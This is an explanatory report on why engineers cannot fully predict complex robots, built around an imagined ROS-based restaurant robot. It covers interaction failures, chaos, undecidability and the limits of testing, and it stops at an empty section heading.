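# Why engineers cannot fully predict the behaviour of complex robots

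## What it means to predict a robot

A robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and does it. Predicting a robot means saying beforehand what it will do in a given situation. Engineers do this well for a factory welding arm, which repeats one movement in a space that people stay out of. They are much worse at predicting robots that move among people and furniture. Schiaffonati (2022) points out in *Explorative Experiments* that even a robot's designers find it very hard to foresee how it will perform in settings that differ only slightly from those of its tests.

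People who write about the problem usually give three reasons: a robot's parts interact in ways nobody listed, its makers and users only partly understand those parts, and tests cover few of the situations the robot will meet. How good these reasons are depends a lot on what one is trying to predict.

### A robot in a restaurant

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and illustrates them with an imagined service robot that helps the waiters in a restaurant. It takes orders, carries food from the kitchen, clears the dishes and wipes the tables. Its body is a TIAGo, a real machine made by PAL Robotics, with a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, laser sensors, a camera that records colour and depth, microphones and a touchscreen. The robot must be able to reach known places, such as the tables and the kitchen pickup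 point. It must not crash into people or go faster than 0.8 metres per second, and it should recharge often enough to keep its battery at 40% or more.

Suppose the kitchen sends the robot to Table 3. The lasers measure the distance to objects around the base, and other sensors count the turns of the wheels. Perception software turns these readings into usable information, such as "there is a chair here". One perception program, the localization program, compares the laser readings and the wheel count with a stored map and keeps a running estimate of the robot's position. A planning program chooses a route. A control program converts the route into a stream of speed commands for the motors, which turn the wheels. Each of these parts, whether hardware or software, is a component, with its own function and its own interface to the rest.

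The programs exchange messages through software called middleware. The restaurant robot uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), the most common middleware in robotics. In ROS, each program is called a node. The laser node publishes its scans on a named channel, and every node that subscribes to it receives them. A layer above the driving components detects blocked paths and requests a new plan, and a layer above that splits a goal like "deliver to Table 3" into tasks. All the nodes run at once and at different rates, so the controller may work with a position estimate that is slightly out of date. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot travels 8 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Chur and colleagues conclude that what one component does depends on the other components, the current mission and how the robot is adapting at that moment.

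This report often uses two pairs of terms from software testing. A fault is a defect in the system, such as a wrong or missing line of code, and a failure occurs when the system does not do what it should. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure if no situation triggers it. Verification is checking whether the system meets its specification, while validation is checking whether the system is right for its real use. A robot can pass one check and fail the other. For example, engineers can verify that a robot stays under a specified 0.8 metres per second, but they need validation to determine whether that is slow enough for a robot carrying hot soup near small children.

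### The belief that robots do only what we programmed

In notes published in the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Her remark is the best-known ancestor of the common belief that a robot does only what its programmers told it to do, so they must know what it will do. But Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out in a footnote that her statement does not contain the word "only". It also leaves open whether the person who gives the order can foresee everything that will follow from it. In another of the notes, Lovelace observed that the engine would often have several sets of effects running at once and influencing each other, and that even tracing them correctly would be difficult.

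Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, also answered a stronger version of the claim, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and then be astonished by the result of the experiment. He thought the belief rested on the fallacy that a mind which knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Even when a programmer has written every line of a program, somebody still has to work out what it will do.

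Turing's other example is harder to dismiss as carelessness on his part. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take roughly 600 million years.

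A system is deterministic if the same state and the same inputs always lead to the same next state. Whether it is predictable depends not only on the system itself but also on who is predicting, what information they have and how much time they have. The Manchester program was deterministic, and Turing could have worked out any reply because he had the program in front of him, but the observer at the other end could not. The restaurant robot is not deterministic in practice, because sensor noise and small variations in its motors make two trips on the same order differ, yet some things about those trips may be quite easy to predict.

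Much of the modern case against the belief comes from the size of programs. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, called it a leftover from the days when one person could write and understand a whole program. Now teams write programs with millions of lines, and no member of the team knows all of it. Portions of a large program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested. So no individual can predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty. (They add a separate argument about robots that learn.)

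This argument is persuasive, but it depends mostly on the claim that the portions of the program interact. If they did not, it would hardly matter that no one knows the whole, because each author could predict his own part and the team could combine the predictions. "Absolute certainty" is also a very high standard, since even a kettle's behaviour cannot be predicted with absolute certainty. And a team with good tools may be able to predict what no single member can. The argument does establish that having written a program does not guarantee knowing what it will do.

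The old belief still holds in some cases. Wallach granted in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response to each. He was worried about machines likely to meet circumstances their designers could not anticipate. He also noted that engineers build separate modules for separate tasks and must then combine them into one working system, so the interactions between modules matter here too.

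### Four things one might predict

Chur and colleagues write out one test of the restaurant robot in full. The robot stands in the kitchen, knows its position and has the map loaded. It receives the coordinates of Table 3. It should plan a path free of collisions, avoid whatever moves into its way, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, stop within 0.3 metres of the table and report that it has finished. An engineer could try to predict at least four things here:

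- the exact motion, meaning where the base is and how fast it moves at each instant;
- the outcome of the task, meaning whether the food gets to Table 3;
- the frequency of failure, meaning how many such trips in a thousand go wrong;
- a limit never crossed, such as the top speed.

It can be easier to predict whether a robot will complete a task than exactly how it will move. *The Marathon 2* (2020) describes a trial of Navigation2, a ROS-based navigation system, on a university campus with students about. Two robots travelled more than the length of a marathon without a collision or any human help. One was a TIAGo, according to *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots* (2023), and the course had 16 waypoints and included a busy bridge and a narrow doorway. Nobody could have predicted the robots' exact paths, because nobody knew where the students would walk, but their arrival at the waypoints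 was much easier to predict. The developers ran the trial themselves and on only one campus, so it is weak evidence about other buildings.

Engineers can sometimes predict a robot's motion without being able to predict its result. For example, a restaurant robot may be required to clean a table by moving its arm along a grid path while holding a sponge. That requirement specifies almost all of the motion, but whether the table ends up clean depends on what the guests spilled.

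Engineers can also predict how often a robot will fail. Suppose 2 deliveries in 100 fail, each independently of the others. With 200 deliveries a week, the manager should expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 failures, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. Nearly every week will have eight failures or fewer, and the manager can plan for that without knowing which deliveries will fail. However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If someone rearranges the tables and the robot can no longer reach one corner, every delivery to that corner will fail and the old failure rate will be of little use. Reliability engineers therefore quote a mean time between failures only for defined conditions.

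Engineers may be able to predict that a robot will stay within a limit even when they can predict nothing else about its behaviour. For example, a few lines of code between the controller and the motors can reduce every command above 0.8 metres per second to 0.8, and whoever writes them need not know where the robot is going. This limits only the command, and the wheels might still turn faster on a ramp or with a faulty motor. The rule against crashing into people is also a limit, but it is far harder to guarantee because it depends on the sensors detecting people and on what those people do. Keeping to both limits does not ensure that the robot is useful, since it could do so by never leaving the kitchen to deliver food.

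### Complicated, complex and unforeseen

Lin and colleagues attribute unpredictability to complexity. In *Engineering complex systems*, a 2004 essay in *Nature*, the engineer J. M. Ottino distinguished complex systems from merely complicated ones. An elaborate mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, because a watchmaker can understand each piece on its own and reassemble the watch from its pieces. In a complex system, such as an ecosystem or the US power grid, studying the parts may not reveal how the whole will behave. Complex systems adapt, and they become organized without a central organizer. Engineers developed many of the power grid's components, but they did not plan how everything would connect.

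By that standard, the restaurant robot on its own looks closer to the watch, since somebody planned its connections. It does adapt a little, in that it replans around obstacles, and among diners and waiters it is part of something that nobody designed. It would be safest to call a robot complex only on grounds like these, which can be checked without knowing how hard it is to predict. If a robot is called complex because it is hard to predict, its complexity can't also explain the difficulty.

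Schiaffonati likewise attributes the difficulty to the complexity of the machine and its interaction with an environment that no one knows beforehand. She imagines a team of robots searching a damaged building for victims of a gas leak. The rescuers can fit long-range sensors, which make the robots slow, or short-range sensors, which leave them faster. She says no method currently exists for predicting which choice is better before the robots are sent in. Designers often learn exactly how a robot behaves only from experiments in the field.

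This looks unforeseeable rather than merely unforeseen. An event is unforeseeable if nobody could have derived it with reasonable effort from the knowledge and methods available at the time, and merely unforeseen if somebody could have but nobody did. Turing's voltages were merely unforeseen. The same would most likely be true of a restaurant robot that loses its position because its wheels slip on a wet kitchen floor, since people know that kitchen floors get wet. What counts as unforeseeable also changes as methods improve. Schiaffonati mentions early work on estimating a robot's performance in places where it has not yet operated, and if such methods mature, her rescuers will be able to choose in advance.

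Predicting a kind of event is also different from predicting a single instance of it. Any engineer can foresee that children will run out from under tables, but not that a child will run out from under Table 5 at ten past eight on Friday. When engineers say "We could not have predicted it", they are often right only about the instance, and a designer usually needs to predict only the kind.

### Emergence and the test of surprise

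Lin and colleagues add that growing complexity may produce emergent behaviours, which nobody programmed. They attribute these behaviours to complexity itself, but it is more useful to say that they arise from the combination of components and are not written in any one of them. For example, a waiter might block the aisle to Table 3. The restaurant robot detects him and plans a route through the other aisle. As it turns away, it loses sight of him, its map of recent obstacles clears, and the first aisle is again the shortest route. So it turns back, sees the waiter, and turns away again. Every component has worked as specified, and none contains an instruction to go back and forth between the aisles.

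*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) uses a different criterion, an emergence test that the two had developed earlier with a colleague. The test has three conditions. First, the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between components in one language. Second, an observer who fully knows that design describes the running system's behaviour in another language. Third, the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Because people are easily surprised, the important factors are how hard the observer must work to understand the link and whether the surprise then fades.

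Ronald and Sipper illustrate this with two imaginary office robots. The first is a mail cart that follows lines painted on the floor. The engineer who lays out the lines understands the geometry and should not be surprised by the cart's behaviour. The second robot collects rubbish at night. Its engineer produced its behaviour through artificial evolution, keeping the variants that performed well. Tests show that it clears 72% of the items it finds. The engineer is confident of that figure but cannot fully explain, in terms of sensors and motors, the strange paths the robot takes. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expected not to understand the behaviour.

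Surprise is probably not a good test of emergence if emergence is supposed to be a fact about the robot. Ronald and Sipper write that engineers come to understand such a process better with years of experience and its emergence subsides, although the process itself need not have changed. The dithering in the aisle still arises from the combination of parts after an engineer has worked out why it happens. A typing error inside one component can also surprise everyone without anything emergent happening. But surprise is a decent measure of how far the people who know the design are from being able to predict the behaviour. Ronald and Sipper use it in much this way when they propose that a product containing any technology that is emergent by their test should get a stringent review of its testing before it goes on sale.

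### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the usual three reasons make an argument that one can check:

1. Interaction. What a complex robot does depends on how its components affect each other and respond to their surroundings, and these combinations are more than its designers can list.
2. Incomplete understanding. Neither the makers nor the users know the components well enough to derive the robot's behaviour in every situation it will meet.
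3. Insufficient testing. The tests before release cover too few situations to reveal what nobody could derive.

Therefore, in some situations that the robot will meet, its designers cannot say in advance how it will behave.

The argument needs both its second and third premises, because an engineer could predict a robot's behaviour either by deriving all of it or by testing every situation. The first premise is a large part of why engineers can do neither. The conclusion is only that engineers cannot predict the robot's detailed behaviour in some situations. They may still know its failure rate or be able to guarantee its top speed.

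Each premise could turn out to be false. Premise 1 would be false if engineers could predict the whole restaurant robot's behaviour by checking each component alone, as they could with Ottino's watch. Then nearly all failures in service would trace back to a fault inside a single component. Chur and colleagues say that robot failures often come from interactions among software components, from single faulty components or from unpredictable surroundings, so whether the premise holds depends on the share of failures from each cause.

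A blind forecast is the natural test of premise 2. An outsider picks the situations, and the design team, working from the design alone, writes down what the robot will do in each before anyone runs it. If teams regularly forecast correctly, even in odd situations, their understanding would be complete enough for the purpose. They would have to say beforehand which of the four things they were forecasting, since a team could predict outcomes well but motion badly.

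Long service would refute Premise 3 if it revealed only kinds of failure that the tests had already shown. The service would have to last much longer than the testing and take place in restaurants that the developers did not choose.

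## Limits on predicting even a fully known machine

If the designers of the restaurant robot knew everything about it, including every line of code, the mass of every part and the response of every motor, Premise 2 would be false, at least of the machine itself. There would still be three well-known reasons to doubt that they could predict its behaviour. Small measurement errors can grow, no program can answer every question about programs, and some processes seem to be predictable only by working through every step. Only some of these limits matter for real robots.

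### Small errors that grow

To predict a motion, one needs to know where it starts, and nobody can measure that exactly. In some systems the error multiplies by the same factor every second. If the initial error is δ and the growth rate is λ, the error after t seconds is δe^(λt). The prediction becomes useless when this reaches Δ, the largest error one can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) = Δ and solving for t gives the horizon of prediction:

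t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives this formula for chaotic systems, which are deterministic systems whose motion stays within bounds even though paths from neighbouring starting points separate exponentially. In these systems, the growth rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a very small error grows.

For example, a light rod 40 cm long, standing on end with a weight on top, falls over with a growth rate λ of about 5 per second. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 mm and the tolerable error is 10 cm, the ratio is 1,000 and the horizon is ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 seconds. A sensor ten times better adds only ln(10)/5, or about 0.46 seconds. Doubling the horizon would take a sensor a thousand times better or a rod four times as long, which has half the growth rate.

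The growth rate therefore matters much more than the sensor, and it varies widely between tasks. Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, estimated it for a real wheeled robot by tracking its position with an overhead camera. λ was about 0.1 per second when the robot followed the walls of a square arena, and about 0.3 per second when it wandered and turned away from obstacles. With the two errors from the rod example, the horizons would be about 69 and 23 seconds. Placing an obstacle in the arena did not change λ for the wandering robot, so the task seemed to matter more than the surroundings. Nehmzow and Walker tested only one robot in one arena, and they wrote that the results needed consolidation.

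The formula is only a rough guide for robots. Boffetta and colleagues stress that a Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time. A real robot's errors are larger, and their growth varies from moment to moment. An error of a centimetre may hardly grow on an open floor, but at a doorpost it may determine whether the robot passes through or hits the frame.

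### The same push, 2,000 times

Contact with objects commonly makes a robot's behaviour hard to predict. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) used an industrial arm to push a square steel block, 9 cm wide, across a flat surface. A rod on the arm touched one side of the block off-centre and moved 15 cm in a straight line at 2 cm per second. The arm was accurate to 0.1 mm, and cameras located the block to within 0.5 mm and half a degree. The arm repeated this push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces.

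The block's final position had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin, a hard plastic, and 11.7 mm on rubbery polyurethane. Its rotation varied by 1.3 to 4.5 degrees. On ABS, another hard plastic, the end points formed at least three clusters. A standard model of pushing predicted that the block would finish 98 mm from its start along one axis. The measured average was 94 mm on plywood, but on Delrin, where the outcome was most repeatable, it was 51 mm, almost 5 cm less than predicted.

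Yu and colleagues also measured friction. It varied across a single sheet, and on Delrin it fell by 22% over 100 passes of the block. On polyurethane it was about 50% higher in some directions than in others, and it rose steeply with speed. Many robot planners use the simplest law of friction, which has one fixed number for each pair of materials.

In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) reanalysed data from a robot arm repeatedly pushing a block and found that most of the scatter had a mechanical explanation. After each push, the arm had dragged the block back by a ring on its top, which left it at a new angle. The next push was the same relative to the block, but it crossed the surface in a direction with different friction. Once they took the starting angle into account, the typical error along one axis on polyurethane fell from 11.4 mm to 1.6 mm. On ABS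 it fell only from 5.3 mm to 3.2 mm, probably because hundreds of pushes had worn the plastic. They seem to have tested their curve on the same pushes they fitted it to, which would make the remaining errors somewhat smaller than they would be on new pushes.

Ma and Rodriguez call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice". Because it is explainable, the experiment is weaker evidence for sensitive dependence than it looks. They did not measure an error growing exponentially, and much of the scatter came from a property of the surface that the usual models leave out. A designer who knew everything would have known about that property.

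Engineers can also predict the scatter. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) repeated short pushes 100 times each, at 11 contact points and many angles. Some pushes moved the block to nearly the same place every time, some left it in a range of places, and some led to separate outcomes. The standard deviation was 10% to 40% of the expected motion. They trained a statistical model to predict both the average motion and the spread, which needed fewer than 1,000 samples, or about five minutes of pushing. A robot could use such a model to choose pushes that bring the block to nearly the same place each time.

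### What feedback does to errors

In these experiments the arm followed a fixed path regardless of where the block went. Most robots measure and correct as they move, and this feedback can shrink errors that would otherwise grow. Suppose an error x grows at a rate λ of 5 per second, and a controller corrects it in proportion to its size, with strength k. The error then changes at the rate (λ − k)x. If k is 8, the error shrinks at 3 per second, and an error of 1 cm falls to half a millimetre after one second.

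Sensor accuracy now limits how small the error can become instead of how long the prediction lasts. A steady measuring error of 0.1 mm leaves the system off target by 0.1 × k/(k − λ), or about 0.27 mm, for as long as the controller runs. But with this simple rule, no value of k works if the correction is delayed by more than 1/λ, which is 0.2 seconds here. Designers of a ROS robot therefore have to add up the delays between its sensors and motors.

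Feedback is the main reason many robot tasks are predictable even though the underlying physics is not. Sometimes the surroundings also help make the robot's behaviour predictable. Nehmzow and Walker note that a wall acts as a physical attractor for a robot that follows it, because the robot keeps returning to the same distance from the wall.

A controller can also make a robot's motion harder to predict. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied controllers that had learned by trial and error to earn a high score in seven simulated tasks. When no controller acted, small differences between two runs neither grew nor shrank on average. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three learning methods produced controllers that made the differences shrink. But all three methods produced chaotic motion in standing, walking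 and running. In one walking task, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge significantly after 50 steps.

On the simple tasks, the third method, Dreamer V3, produced a stable score but mildly chaotic motion, which kept wandering within the region that earned a high score. An engineer could have predicted that the pole would stay up, but not exactly where the cart would be. In the walking and running tasks, even the score was sensitive to small changes. These results come from simulations and apply to these learned controllers, not to feedback in general. Young and Pugeault also reduced the chaos by penalising error growth during training.

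Sensitive dependence mainly limits how well engineers can predict a robot's exact motion. It is worst when the robot balances, collides or walks, and a good controller can often remove it.

### Questions that no program can always answer

The argument from undecidability would apply even if every measurement were perfect. It starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D reads its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way,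 so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever output a speed command above 0.8 metres per second. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites the theorem among the known limits on predicting software.

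The halting problem has a counterpart for machines that move. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model with a list of modes, such as "drive" and "turn". In each mode, quantities like position and speed change continuously according to equations, and conditions determine when the model jumps to another mode. The reachability question is whether the model can ever get from its starting state into a given set of states, such as those in which the robot touches a person. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can answer this question for all hybrid automata. A continuous quantity with unlimited precision can store a count of any size, so a hybrid automaton can imitate any computer program, and an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem. Henzinger and colleagues also identified restricted classes for which an algorithm does exist.

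These theorems apply to methods that must give the right answer for every program. An engineer needs an answer for only one program, and can choose how to write it. The speed limiter described earlier is only a few lines long, and anyone can prove by reading them that it never passes on a command above 0.8 metres per second, whatever the rest of the software does. If a checking tool returns "unknown", the programmer can simplify the code until the tool can analyse it. Many practical questions also cover only a limited period. An engineer can find out what a program will do in its next million steps, from a known state and with known inputs, by running it for a million steps.

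The proofs also assume unlimited memory or unlimited precision, and a real computer has neither. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If the computer is deterministic and receives no input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever. So in principle, running it for 2ⁿ steps is enough to find out whether it will ever stop.

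Engineers cannot check every case individually, because a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. For 300 bits, which fit into 38 bytes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a robot with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 20 billion digits. Engineers would also have to consider every sequence of sensor readings the robot could receive while running.

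Undecidability in the strict sense is therefore too general to show that any particular robot is unpredictable. Real robots do, however, have too many states to check one at a time. A proof can still cover all the states at once, as the proof about the speed limiter does.

### Processes without a shortcut

An engineer can use a formula to calculate the height of a falling stone after three seconds without calculating its height at each earlier moment. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and the only way to learn its result is to carry out the steps.

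Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, illustrates this with rule 110, a system made of a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The middle cell becomes 0 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 for the other five combinations. Despite this simple rule, patterns form, travel along the row, collide and change each other, and with a suitable starting row the system can carry out any computation. Gershenson concludes that nobody can know the future state of rule 110 without running it.

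He rightly distinguishes this from chaos, because every cell is exactly 0 or 1 and there is no measurement error to grow. He attributes it to interactions, which he thinks generate information that the starting conditions did not contain. This is doubtful for rule 110, because the starting row and the table of eight cases determine every later row. The information is new only to someone who has not yet computed those rows. Turing made much the same point when he distinguished knowing a fact from knowing its consequences.

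The more serious objection is that running a process is itself a way of predicting it. Designers who knew the robot and its situation completely could run its software in a simulator beforehand, perhaps faster than the robot runs it. (Real simulators differ from the world, a difference that roboticists call the reality gap.) Irreducibility would make the prediction take more computing time, but they could still make it. It becomes a problem when they want predictions for many situations, because without a shortcut each may need its own run.

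A robot's overall behaviour may also be much easier to predict than its exact movements. Yampolskiy cites a finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when one describes only their large-scale behaviour. So even if nobody could shorten the calculation of a robot's exact path, someone might still be able to predict whether the soup reaches Table 3.

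Yampolskiy's proof is about systems more intelligent than any person. He argues that a person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof has a gap, because a person could predict the decisions by running a copy of the system without being able to make them unaided. The proof also applies only to predicting specific actions precisely and consistently. Yampolskiy grants that the outcome may be predictable when the actions are not. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win.

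Gershenson accepts that the traditional method of isolating a problem and solving it in advance works for bridges, cars and computers, which have few variables that do not affect each other much. For problems that keep changing, he recommends building systems that adapt. In his example, each traffic light gives preference to the street with more waiting or approaching vehicles, and he reports that this cut waiting times by more than half. Drivers can no longer look up when a light will turn green, but they can expect a shorter wait. Such adaptation makes a system's detailed behaviour harder to predict, though it may make the overall result more reliable.

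### A known machine in an unknown restaurant

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes, because these systems evolve, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states. They use this to argue that machines will never have general intelligence, but it also bears on prediction.

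The formal part of their case is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They use a gamble from Ole Peters in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. The 2% failure rate in the earlier delivery example could be similarly misleading, since it might be an average over 49 restaurants with no failures and one where every delivery fails.

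Non-ergodicity does not by itself prevent prediction, since anyone can calculate both averages for the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case does not carry over to real complex systems. Their conclusion must therefore rest on the claim that nobody can obtain adequate models of such systems. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex. That would include the steel and soil of a bridge, yet engineers predict well enough whether a bridge will stand. A partial model is often enough, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that partial models exist. Their argument is too general to help a designer identify which predictions about a robot will fail.

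They object that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and initial conditions. They say explicitly that they do not claim its dynamics are uncomputable once someone knows them. The objection therefore applies to the people around a machine, but not to a machine whose designers know every part. The designers of the restaurant robot might know all of its code and still have no model that predicts when a diner will push back a chair.

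## How working parts produce failures together

Designers may know every component of the restaurant robot without having worked out what the components will do together. Premise 1 holds only if robots often fail because of how their parts interact, even though each part works correctly.

### Breakdowns, faults and interaction failures

An interaction failure arises from how components combine, though each may work as specified. A burnt-out motor is a breakdown, which a mechanic can fix by fitting another motor of the same type. A control program that turns the wheels backwards contains a fault. A new copy would have the same fault, but an engineer can find it by comparing the program with its specification. Neither remedy helps when the restaurant robot keeps switching between two aisles, because new parts would behave the same way and every part already matches its specification.

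Whether a failure counts as a component fault or an interaction failure depends on how much the specification covers. For example, the localization program might slow down when the restaurant is full, so the robot's position estimate arrives late and it clips a chair. If the specification sets a time limit, the program has a fault. If it sets none, every component has worked as specified and this is an interaction failure. After an accident, investigators can nearly always think of a clause that some component's specification should have contained, and then assign the failure to that component. Two careful people could therefore count very different numbers of interaction failures in the same set of accidents.

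Incomplete specifications seem to be normal in robotics. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, report on a workshop of 53 researchers and engineers. They call a robot's layers "leaky", meaning that a layer's behaviour changes in ways its documentation and specification do not capture. They add that the middleware's settings depend on each other and are scattered across source code, configuration files and deployment files.

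### Counting the combinations

A robot with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of components and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. With 20 components, it has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 2²⁰ − 21, or 1,048,555, groups of two or more in total. Adding a 21st component, even one as simple as a battery gauge, creates 20 more pairs and 190 more groups of three.

Most of these groups are harmless. Many pairs of components exchange no messages, and an engineer can list the ROS nodes that publish or subscribe to each channel and find far fewer than 190 links. But two nodes with no channel in common may still share a processor, a battery or an arm. A pair may also interact safely in one state and badly in another, so there are more cases to consider than pairs. The count explains why nobody lists every combination, but it does not measure how many cause trouble.

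### Mismatched assumptions

ROS checks that a message has the right format, but not that the sender and receiver interpret it the same way. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) examined 228 questions that developers had posted on a ROS help forum. It found 12 broad categories of misconfiguration with 50 subcategories, and existing research tools did not address 27 of the subcategories. Many misconfigurations arise because components depend on assumptions that nobody has documented and no software checks.

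One such assumption concerns units. A planner may give a turning speed in radians per second while the motor driver takes degrees per second. A radian is about 57 degrees, so the robot would turn 57 times too slowly. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mismatch of this kind in 1999, when the spacecraft entered the planet's atmosphere instead of going into orbit. According to the *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the contractor Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English units instead of the specified metric ones. Since the specification named the units, this could strictly be called the supplier's fault, but the failure occurred only when another team used the numbers.

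Components may also measure position in different coordinate frames, meaning from different origins or along different axes. If the restaurant robot's camera measures from a point 10 cm above the arm's origin, and nobody has configured the conversion, the arm will reach 10 cm too low for every glass.

Old data causes a similar mismatch. A report that the aisle is clear may be true when the perception node publishes it but false by the time the planner reads it. Canelas and colleagues call such data stale, and note that a motion planner needs timely estimates of where the robot and any moving obstacles are.

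### Timing, order and shared resources

The order in which messages arrive can determine whether a program works. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Navigation2, the navigation system used in the campus marathon. When a new map arrived, one routine in the localization node deleted the old map from memory. Another routine used the map to interpret each laser scan. If a scan arrived during the deletion, the scan routine tried to read a map that was no longer there, and the program crashed. An engineer who tested either routine alone would have found nothing wrong. Five messages can arrive in 120 orders, and if only one order causes a crash, developers may run the robot for a long time before they see it.

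Contention occurs when components need the same resource at the same time. The resource may be a processor, a joint of the arm or a turn to run. MAVROS, which connects ROS to drone autopilots, had a bug involving contention for a turn to run. A routine waited for a reply handler to finish, but the scheduling rules let only one of the two run at a time. The handler could not start until the routine ended, so both waited for ever, a situation called a deadlock.

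Memory can be the scarce resource too. Canelas and colleagues describe a viewer that needs three matching images, one from each of two cameras and a third that another node computes from them. The computation takes so long that newer camera images push the originals out of the viewer's queue before the third image is ready. The viewer then discards the images it has, because they do not match. A developer can relieve this contention by lengthening the queue, but an overlong queue delays messages, which makes the data staler and can cause a mismatch in data age.

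### Opposite commands and feedback

Engineers add features to a robot one at a time, and two features may send opposing commands. Canelas and colleagues found cases in which several nodes published to a channel meant for only one. Suppose the restaurant robot's navigation node sends 20 speed commands a second, and someone adds a feature that sends a stop command five times a second while a child is near. If the motors obey the latest command, the next navigation command replaces each stop command within 50 milliseconds. The stop command is then in effect for at most a quarter of the time, although both features are sending the commands they were designed to send.

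Components can also affect each other through the robot's body, without exchanging messages. If the restaurant robot tips forward by 2 degrees whenever it brakes, a laser 10 cm above the floor will hit the floor about 2.9 metres ahead (0.1/tan 2°). The perception program reports the floor as an obstacle, so the controller keeps braking until the robot has stopped and rocked back. The obstacle then disappears and the robot sets off again, but the cycle restarts whenever it brakes. A list of ROS channels would not reveal this loop, because part of it runs through the suspension.

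A robot's surroundings can also form part of a feedback loop. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that during gridlock on 4 July 2026, some of Waymo's driverless taxis idled in traffic until their batteries ran out. The stranded cars then blocked traffic for hours.

### Four programs on time and a late robot

Timing can defeat the robot even if every message arrives in order. Suppose a child steps out in front of the restaurant robot as it travels at 0.8 metres per second. The following delays are invented, and each program finishes within the deadline that its own team has set:

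| Stage | Time taken | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 100 ms | 0.08 m |
| Localization | 100 ms | 0.08 m |
| Planning | 200 ms | 0.16 m |
| Control | 50 ms | 0.04 m |
| Total | 450 ms | 0.36 m |

The robot moves 0.36 metres before it begins to react. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 0.8²/2 = 0.32 metres to stop. It will hit a child who appears half a metre ahead, even though all four teams can show that their programs were on time.

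The true delay may be longer. Each program runs in cycles, and a message that arrives just after a cycle starts must wait for the next one. If each cycle lasts as long as the processing time in the table, the worst case is twice the total, or 0.9 seconds, during which the robot moves 0.72 metres. Messages also take time to travel between programs. Le Goues and colleagues warn that cameras and laser scanners now produce so much data that developers can no longer assume "trivial communications delays".

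Anyone who adds up the four delays can predict this failure. To keep the robot from travelling more than 20 cm before it reacts, the designers can limit the total delay to 250 milliseconds, or keep it at 450 milliseconds and lower the top speed to 0.44 metres per second. The hard part is noticing that the sum matters, because it isn't in any team's specification.

### Interaction bugs in ROS software

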